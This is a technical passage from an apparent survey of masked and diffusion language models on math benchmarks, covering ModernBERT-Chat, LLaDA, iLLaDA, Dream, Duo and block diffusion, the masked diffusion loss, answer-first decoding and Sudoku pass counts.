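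ModernBERT-Chat has two sets of published GSM8K scores. Its model card lists 17.1% for the larger model and 5.9% for the smaller one, as does dLLM's November 2025 report on v0, *BERTs that chat with diffusion*. The same researchers' 2026 paper gives 9.3% and 3.6% for v0.1 and does not explain the change.

Different test settings are one possible explanation. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both versions have the same scores in the report as in the paper. That would make sense if the researchers had tested the same weights twice, but they may have copied the scores from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues also warn that masked diffusion models are very sensitive to settings. In their tests of larger models, a single change, such as writing four tokens per pass, could lower accuracy sharply.

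A score of 17.1% would put ModernBERT-Chat ahead of Qwen's chat version rather than behind it. With either score, it is below the original Qwen1.5-0.5B. The Qwen scores come from Qwen's own developers, and the two may not be comparable because the November report took them from separate publications. I would put little weight on whether ModernBERT-Chat is ahead of or behind the chat version.

### Answering with a single masked token

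ModernBERT looks much stronger when it does not have to write a sequence. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *TIL*, fine-tuned the larger version to answer with one token. The prompt lists lettered options and ends with a single mask symbol, and the program picks the option letter the model rates most probable. Every output therefore matches an option, and using a single mask avoids having to set an answer length or reconcile conflicting predictions for different blanks.

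Clavié and colleagues trained the model on 20 million examples from an existing collection of instructions, filtered to those with one-token answers. The answer task made up 80% of the training. The rest was meant to be ordinary masked training, but a coding mistake made the mask symbol the correct prediction for every blank. They kept the mistake because that version did better than versions with correct masked training or no masked training. They suspect it acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

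ModernBERT-Large-Instruct scored 43.1% on MMLU. SmolLM2, a decoder with 360 million parameters, scored 35.8%, and a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters scored 45.8%. This suggests that a masked encoder can perform comparably to decoders of its size or somewhat larger on this kind of test.

ModernBERT-Chat has the same pretrained encoder but scored only 29.6% on MMLU in the paper and 33.5% in the earlier report. Learning to write may not explain the whole gap, because the two models were trained on different instructions and only one was trained to choose letters. RoBERTa scored 33.1% with the single-letter method and 33.8% when Amador Díaz López had it write out the option. Writing a few words that already appear in the prompt does not seem to have lowered its score much, though the training and the number of test questions differed.

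With the single-token method, the model cannot write out intermediate results. Given a word problem with lettered options, it would have to do the whole calculation in one pass, like the BERT that Piekos and colleagues trained on AQuA-RAT. Clavié and colleagues did not test the method on GSM8K, and its MMLU score is weak evidence of how it would do there.

### Pretraining data, model size and the masked objective

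The gap between ModernBERT-Chat and Qwen on GSM8K could come from the pretraining text, model size or the masked objective. No available comparison changes only one of these.

The evidence that pretraining data matter is clearest on MMLU. Clavié and colleagues gave the same single-token training to GTE-en-MLM-Large, which has an architecture very similar to ModernBERT's but was pretrained on less text, with less variety. It scored 36.7%, 6.4 points below ModernBERT. RoBERTa, which has an older architecture, scored only 3.6 points below GTE-en-MLM-Large. Clavié and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the architecture. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa on ARC-Easy is consistent with this, since RoBERTa has BERT's design but better training.

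The amount of text alone is unlikely to explain the low GSM8K score. ModernBERT was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of English and code, according to Replicate's *ModernBERT-base*. The largest Ettin decoder was trained on no more text and solved 32.0% of GSM8K, although it had two and a half times as many parameters as the larger ModernBERT. The content of the text may matter more, but these comparisons do not test that.

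The most useful evidence about the masked objective comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a newer decoder that Zhou and colleagues also converted. They fine-tuned it with the same masked diffusion loss on the same instructions, plus some about programming. It solved 29.3% of GSM8K, about three times as many problems as the larger ModernBERT-Chat in the same paper. Both models learned to write by filling in blanks, so that method cannot be the only reason for ModernBERT's low score. Qwen3's earlier training must have helped, but the training data, the next-token objective and the model's extra 200 million parameters could all have contributed.

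The conversion also seems to have lowered the model's accuracy. The original Qwen3-0.6B scored 59.6% in its developers' own tests, while the converted version scored 29.3%. A second converted version, which fills in one block of 32 tokens at a time from left to right, scored 46.3%, so part of the drop may come from filling in a long response in any order. The drop doesn't measure how good masked training is in general, because fine-tuning also had to teach a decoder a new task and the tests may have used different prompts.

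ModernBERT's original pretraining never hid most of a text, so dLLM's November report tested whether additional pretraining at all masking rates would help before fine-tuning on a small set of instructions. The additional pretraining lowered the loss at the start of fine-tuning, but models with and without it ended at similar values. The report did not compare these models on GSM8K, where a small difference in loss might still matter.

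Model size visibly affects GSM8K scores. The larger ModernBERT-Chat solved more than twice as many problems as the smaller one in both sets of scores. On ARC-Easy, the larger BERT scored only 2.2 points higher than the smaller one. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025), the technical report on ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, also names size as a likely factor, because instruction tuning had helped large encoder-decoders more than small ones.

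The ModernBERT-Chat researchers found that additional pretraining on a large set of web pages barely reduced the loss. In dLLM's *BERT Chat*, they first suspected that a model with a few hundred million parameters was too small to learn to fill in text at every masking rate. In the later version of the report, they instead suggested that ModernBERT had already learned most of what such text could teach it. Testing a larger encoder would help to decide between these explanations, but they noted that large pretrained BERTs are rare and that training one was beyond their budget.

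## Large masked models that write mathematical solutions

ModernBERT-Chat solved fewer than a fifth of GSM8K's problems, but it was small, and its pretraining had never masked most of a text. Since 2025, researchers have used every masking rate to train masked models about twenty times larger. The best come close to decoders of similar size on GSM8K, though how close depends partly on the order in which the program commits their tokens.

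### The masked diffusion loss

BERT trains with about 15% of each text hidden. For a masked diffusion language model, the software draws a new rate t between 0 and 1 for each text, then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, use the loss

$$L_{\text{diffusion}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

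where M is the set of masked positions, $\tilde{x}$ is the partly masked text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts, rates and choices of positions. The sum has the same form as BERT's masked loss. Dividing by t makes up for the varying number of terms. In a text of 40 tokens, a rate of 0.1 masks about 4 tokens, and each counts ten times. A rate of 1 masks all 40, and each counts once.

With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which causal training minimises directly. BERT's loss is not such a bound. For the two-digit answer, suppose 19 and 20 each have a probability of one half, the model's predictions match the true probabilities, and the correct answer is 19. In an equivalent form of the loss, the software masks both digits half the time and one digit the other half. With both masked, each correct digit has a probability of one half,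 so the loss is 2 log 2. With one masked, the visible digit determines the other, so the loss is zero. The average is log 2, which equals the negative log-likelihood of 19.

This works because the loss averages over the orders in which a program could fill the blanks one at a time. The loss is therefore still a bound when the model's predictions are inconsistent across orders. Suppose 19 has a probability of 0.5 when the first digit is filled first and 0.4 when the second digit is filled first. The loss is the average of −log 0.5 and −log 0.4, or 0.805. A program that picks the order at random writes 19 with a probability of 0.45, and −log 0.45 is 0.799, slightly below the loss. The model's predictions may not fit any joint distribution, but filling the blanks in a random order defines one, and training improves a bound on the probability it assigns to the training text.

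The bound assumes that the model fills in masked tokens in a random order. In practice, programs usually keep the most confident predictions first, which tends to give better text but samples from a different distribution.

### LLaDA-8B

Nie and colleagues used this loss to train LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, from random weights on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its architecture resembles that of Llama 3, except that every token can attend to every other, as in an encoder. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the responses.

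LLaDA writes by filling in blanks over several passes, keeping the most confident predictions first, as in the BERT experiments. Nie and colleagues padded short training responses with end tokens, so the model can fill unneeded blanks with them. The developer still has to set a maximum length but doesn't need to know the exact length in advance.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA and the Llama models themselves and took Qwen2.5's scores from other publications.

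| Model | Pretraining tokens | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 14.3 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | 85.4 | 91.6 |

A bidirectional model trained on masked text can write solutions to word problems, but LLaDA's 17.6-point lead over Llama 3 before instruction tuning is weak evidence that masked training is better. Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in the training data explain LLaDA's strength in mathematics. The lead disappeared after instruction tuning, which included reinforcement learning for Llama 3 but not for LLaDA.

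Nie and colleagues trained decoders on LLaDA's data, which allows a fairer comparison. At 1 billion parameters, the decoder and LLaDA had the same architecture and settings except where the two methods required differences. At the larger scale, their sizes differed slightly. For the same amount of computation, LLaDA did better than the decoders on GSM8K and worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Nie and colleagues show these results only in graphs, and they lacked the resources to train a decoder with as much computation as the final LLaDA.

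The LLaDA paper discusses whether GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data. Leakage would have helped the decoders too, since they were trained on the same data, and LLaDA also did well on newly created problems of a similar kind.

### Results after LLaDA

Dream 7B is a masked model whose developers started with the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, a decoder, and continued training on 0.6 trillion tokens with a diffusion objective. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) report that Dream 7B scored 81.0% on GSM8K after instruction tuning. They trained their own model, iLLaDA, from random weights on 12 trillion tokens. It scored 81.9% before instruction tuning and 89.0% after, compared with 78.9% and 91.6% for Qwen2.5 7B.

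iLLaDA's lead before instruction tuning depends on which Qwen score one uses. The 78.9% comes from Dream's developers, but the first LLaDA paper cites 85.4% for the same model, which would put Qwen ahead. On the harder MATH problems, Qwen led after instruction tuning by 75.5% to 56.7%. The iLLaDA researchers think much of the remaining gap comes from Qwen's reinforcement learning, which their model did not receive.

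Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to a masked model than to a decoder. A decoder can write a given text in only one order, so the probability of the text is a simple product. A masked model can reach the same text through an enormous number of orders. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, treat each pass as two decisions: which token to predict at each blank, and which predictions to keep. Earlier methods rewarded only the first decision. To make the second one trainable, the program picks masked positions at random, with probabilities

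$$p(k)=\frac{\exp(v_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/\tau)}$$

where $v_k$ is the log-probability of the token predicted at position k, and the sum covers all masked positions. With τ = 1, two predictions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 have a 75% and a 25% chance of being first. If the final answer is right, training makes both the tokens and the order more likely.

This raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 79.8% to 87.1% with 512 output tokens. The same method with rewards only for the tokens reached 84.8%. Learning the order therefore added 2.3 points, well above the variation of 0.2 points or less that Raajesh and colleagues saw between training runs.

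Newer work improves the writing procedure instead. Normally, only the committed tokens carry over from one pass to the next, and the model recomputes all its vectors. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, feed the final vectors of each pass into the first layer of the next. With 256 output tokens, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 86.7% to 89.0% on SVAMP. DeductReasoner's best SVAMP score was 63.6%, though with a far smaller encoder. Additional training probably explains only a little of the GSM8K gain, because when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on the same worked solutions without carrying vectors over, its score rose only from 79.9% to 80.6%.

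*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier, much as Cobbe and colleagues did for GPT-3. Using the verifier to choose among four complete solutions raised LLaDA's score from 79.2% to 87.6% and Dream's from 77.3% to 89.6%, but took about four times the computation.

Oh and colleagues also used the verifier while the model was writing. After each block of 32 tokens, the verifier estimates whether the solution will be right, and the program rewrites the block if the estimate is low. In tests on a version of LLaDA fine-tuned on GSM8K, this corrected 154 wrong solutions, and in 114 of them the first change came in the first block. The researchers explain that the first block fixes how the model interprets the problem, such as which quantity to find, and that later text tends to confirm that interpretation. Many of the errors therefore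 seem to begin in understanding the problem or planning the solution, before most of the calculation.

Some diffusion models can also write from left to right, like a decoder. In tests in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion scored 88.4% on GSM8K in diffusion mode and 87.9% when writing from left to right. On MATH-500, it scored 74.8% in diffusion mode and 77.6% from left to right. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.6% on GSM8K in diffusion mode. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion models to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

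### Answers that come before the reasoning

Written steps cannot help if the program commits the answer before them, which may be one reason why BERT's rationales did not improve its answers. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, measured how often this happens in larger masked models. They call a response answer-first if the program commits the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. They compared two ways of writing, using LLaDA-8B with 512 blanks. In free order, the program can commit a token at any blank. In near left-to-right order, it can commit tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. Both use the same model, number of passes and number of tokens committed per pass.

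The table shows accuracy on 1,069 GSM8K questions. Both prompts ask the model to finish with its answer in a set format.

| Prompt | Free order | Near left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Format instruction only | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 74.3 | 83.2 |

Adding a sentence that asked LLaDA for steps lowered its accuracy in free order by 2.6 points, while the change in the near left-to-right order was within the margin of error. LLaDA wrote reasoning in nearly all its responses even without the added sentence, so the sentence did little to make it reason more. But the sentence raised the share of answer-first responses in free order from 15.9% to 24.5%.

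The near left-to-right order helped most with responses that had given the answer first. With only the format instruction, this order corrected 59.5% of the wrong answer-first responses and 16.4% of the other wrong responses. The difference is suggestive, but Yeom and colleagues did not control which responses were answer-first, and the questions behind those responses may have differed in other ways.

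A third prompt asked for the answer alone. Both orders then produced identical outputs, because a response of a few tokens fits inside the 16-position window. On a separate set of 247 questions, LLaDA scored 45.7% when it gave only the answer. When it could write reasoning, it scored 77.7% in free order and 84.6% in near left-to-right order. Written steps therefore help a masked model considerably, even when the program commits some of them late.

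Yeom and colleagues point out that every pass processes the whole question, so an early answer committed after several passes may result from a good deal of computation rather than a guess. But the answer cannot use steps that are still masked, and the program will not revise it.

### MATH-500 with different output lengths

The competition problems of MATH-500 need longer solutions, so Yeom and colleagues varied the number of blanks. They also tested Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with additional preference training. In the table, "late" is the share of reasoning tokens that the model commits after the answer in free order, and "gain" is how many points the near left-to-right order adds to accuracy.

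| Blanks | LLaDA-8B late | Gain | LLaDA-1.5 late | Gain | Dream late | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

With few blanks, most of LLaDA-8B's output was text written too late to affect the answer. At 512 blanks, only 22% of the positions held reasoning committed before the answer when the model filled them in free order, compared with 95% when it filled them nearly left to right. Changing the order raised the score about as much as doubling the output did. LLaDA-8B scored 29.6% with 256 blanks filled nearly left to right and 27.5% with 512 filled in free order.

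Dream does not follow this pattern. It usually committed its answer after the reasoning, possibly because it began as a decoder, yet the near left-to-right order still seemed to help. Some of the gain at 1,024 blanks arose because 54 of Dream's free-order responses filled all the available space, and every one was wrong. Without such responses, the gains at the three lengths fall to between 1.0 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

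Yeom and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 128 positions wide with LLaDA-8B. All of them beat free order, but accuracy did not rise steadily as the model committed to its answer later.

### Delaying only the answer

Using a near left-to-right order changes the time at which every token commits, so another experiment delayed only the answer. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions, with wrong options of about the same size as the right one. The output had 280 blanks for reasoning and one for the answer letter. In one version, the program could not commit the letter until pass 140, about halfway through. In the comparison version, it instead delayed one reasoning token that would otherwise have committed at almost the same time as the letter. The figures are percent accuracy.

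| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Difference between delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 2.2 |
| Dream 7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 13.9 |

In all three models, delaying the answer helped more than delaying a reasoning token. The two versions differ only in which token the program holds back, so this result is stronger evidence that early answers cause errors than the comparison of answer-first responses.

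The result does not translate directly into ordinary GSM8K scores. Reserving a blank for the letter made the models fill it in very early. LLaDA-8B normally did so after 2% of the passes and Dream after 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% for their answers when they wrote freely on MATH-500. A delay therefore has more room to help in this format. The wrong options came from other problems, so they did not include the results of typical mistakes. Yeom and colleagues also matched the two delayed tokens on timing but not on influence, so delaying another important token might have helped as much.

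Dream gained more from the delay than LLaDA did, but it also had more room to improve, and the researchers could not explain why it did so poorly without the delay. Its larger gain therefore does not mean that it settles on answers more prematurely than LLaDA does. The delay removed a net 25% of the errors each LLaDA model made without it, and 32% of Dream's.

In programming tasks, where the answer isn't a short item at the end of an explanation, the near left-to-right order made no measurable difference.

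### Writing one block at a time

Block diffusion builds a partial left-to-right order into the model's training. The software divides a text into blocks $B_1,\dots,B_K$, and the model writes each one by filling in blanks, given the finished blocks before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(B_k\mid B_1,\dots,B_{k-1})$$

Writing in blocks of one token follows the chain rule, as a decoder does, and writing the whole text as a single block is ordinary masked diffusion. With blocks of intermediate size, the model cannot fill in an answer several blocks ahead before it writes the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' version can also store the keys and values of finished blocks, which avoids much of the recomputation that makes bidirectional writing slow.

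A model trained on the ordinary masked loss can also write in blocks. iLLaDA adds a new block of mask symbols whenever the previous one is filled and stops once it has written an end token, so there is no need to choose the length of a solution in advance.

Zhou and colleagues converted Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary masked diffusion and with block training. On GSM8K, the ordinary version scored 29.3%, the block version 46.3% and the original model 59.6%. On the harder MATH problems, their scores were 8.7%, 12.9% and 32.4%, respectively. On HumanEval, a programming test, however, the block version scored 46.3%, above the original's 32.3%.

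The 17-point difference on GSM8K can't be attributed to the order of writing alone, because the two versions were also trained differently. The block version learned to fill each block with all the earlier text intact, while the other version often had to predict words in the middle of a response that was almost entirely masked. Both used the same instruction data, but the block version trained on sequences of up to 512 tokens and the other on up to 1,024. Yeom and colleagues' comparison isolates the order better because they kept the weights fixed, and it showed a smaller difference of 5.6 to 8.9 points on GSM8K.

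### A diffusion model that beat a matched decoder

In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained one decoder and three diffusion models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned all four on 385,000 problems based on GSM8K's training set. During the test, every model wrote from left to right, one token at a time.

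| Model | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Duo (random replacement of tokens) | 65.8 |
| Decoder | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 58.8 |
| Eso-LM (masked diffusion with causal attention) | 33.4 |

Unlike masked models, Duo, the winner, is trained on text with tokens replaced by random ones from the vocabulary, so it has to work out which tokens are wrong as well as what should replace them. BERT's training does this on a small scale, swapping 10% of the selected tokens for random ones. Duo can also change a token several times while writing, which a masked model normally cannot.

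Duo solved about 38 more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems than the decoder did, too few to establish that its training is better for mathematics. The result is stronger evidence that a model with bidirectional attention can match a decoder trained on the same text. The masked model's 4.1-point deficit conflicts with the LLaDA experiments, in which masked models did better than matched decoders on GSM8K. Those experiments compared pretrained models and did not restrict them to writing from left to right, and either difference could have changed the outcome.

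The other results do not fit the idea that bidirectional models are better at understanding than at writing. The decoder beat all the diffusion models on six multiple-choice tests, including RACE, a reading test where it scored 36.2% and the masked model scored 34.7%. On ARC-Easy, the scores were 72.7% and 50.5%. The scoring method may explain part of the gap, because a diffusion model gives only a bound on the probability of each answer option. In the iLLaDA experiments, replacing that bound with a confidence-based score raised accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by 0.6 to 2.3 points, much less than the 22.2-point gap on ARC-Easy.

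Being better at predicting text also did not always mean being better at solving problems. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that masked diffusion needs about 14 times as much computation as a decoder to reach the same loss on new text, and that Duo needs about 23 times as much. Yet Duo scored highest on GSM8K. Masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much computation as a decoder before they dropped the 1/t weight from the training loss. At low masking rates, that weight lets a few tokens dominate the loss, which makes training less stable.

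### Sudoku and the number of passes

Generating tokens in any order is more useful when the easiest part of a problem could be anywhere. In a Sudoku, the clues may determine a cell at the bottom right before one at the top left, but a decoder that fills the grid in reading order has to commit to the top-left cell first.

A masked model can fill the easiest cell first if the program can find it. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) argued for choosing the order adaptively in puzzles like Sudoku. One adaptive rule picks the blank with the largest gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trained a small network to choose the next cell for a masked model with a billion parameters. On Sudoku, the learned order clearly beat random order, several rules based on the model's confidence, and an order based on how people solve the puzzles.

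A good order matters because a wrong digit is hard to remove. Oh and colleagues took 77 small Sudokus that LLaDA had failed, masked just the incorrect cells and had the model fill them again. This repaired only 6 puzzles. When they masked a single incorrect cell, the model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 87%, because the rest of the text still supported it.

Sudoku also shows how many passes a fully correct output can require. Suppose a row has nine blank cells that must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once, in any order, and the model's predictions are exact. If the program fills one cell per pass, it never repeats a digit. If it fills three cells per pass and chooses each digit independently, the first three differ with a probability of 504/729. The probability is 120/216 for the next three, with six digits left, and 6/27 for the last three. Multiplying these gives an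 8.5% chance that the whole row is valid. If the program fills all nine cells at once, about one row in a thousand is valid.

Any two blanks in such a row depend on each other until the program has filled one of them. To rule out repeats, the program must fill only one cell per pass, so longer rows take more passes. Scoring predictions one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each prediction is exact.

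Using fewer passes harms most written solutions less than it harms this row, because many of the words in a solution hardly depend on each other. When Zhong and colleagues tested the original LLaDA with 256 output tokens, halving the number of passes lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 78.6% to 76.0%.
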